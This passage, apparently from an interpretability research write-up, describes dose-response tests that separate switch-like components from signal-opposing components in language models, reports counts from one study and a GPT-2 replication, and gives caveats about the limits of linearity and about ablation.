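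Varying the dose can tell the two apart. A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while the response of one that opposes the signal proportionally should follow a straight line. Lines fitted to responses at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses to within about 9% of each component's response range. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by passing it on. In GPT-2's names task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the main signal.

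A path analysis can reveal these negative paths before anyone removes anything, as long as it reports signs and includes more than the strongest positive path. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so their 52 to 16 split is not typical of whole models. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Setting a neuron to zero can push it well outside that range, where its measured slope no longer predicts the response.
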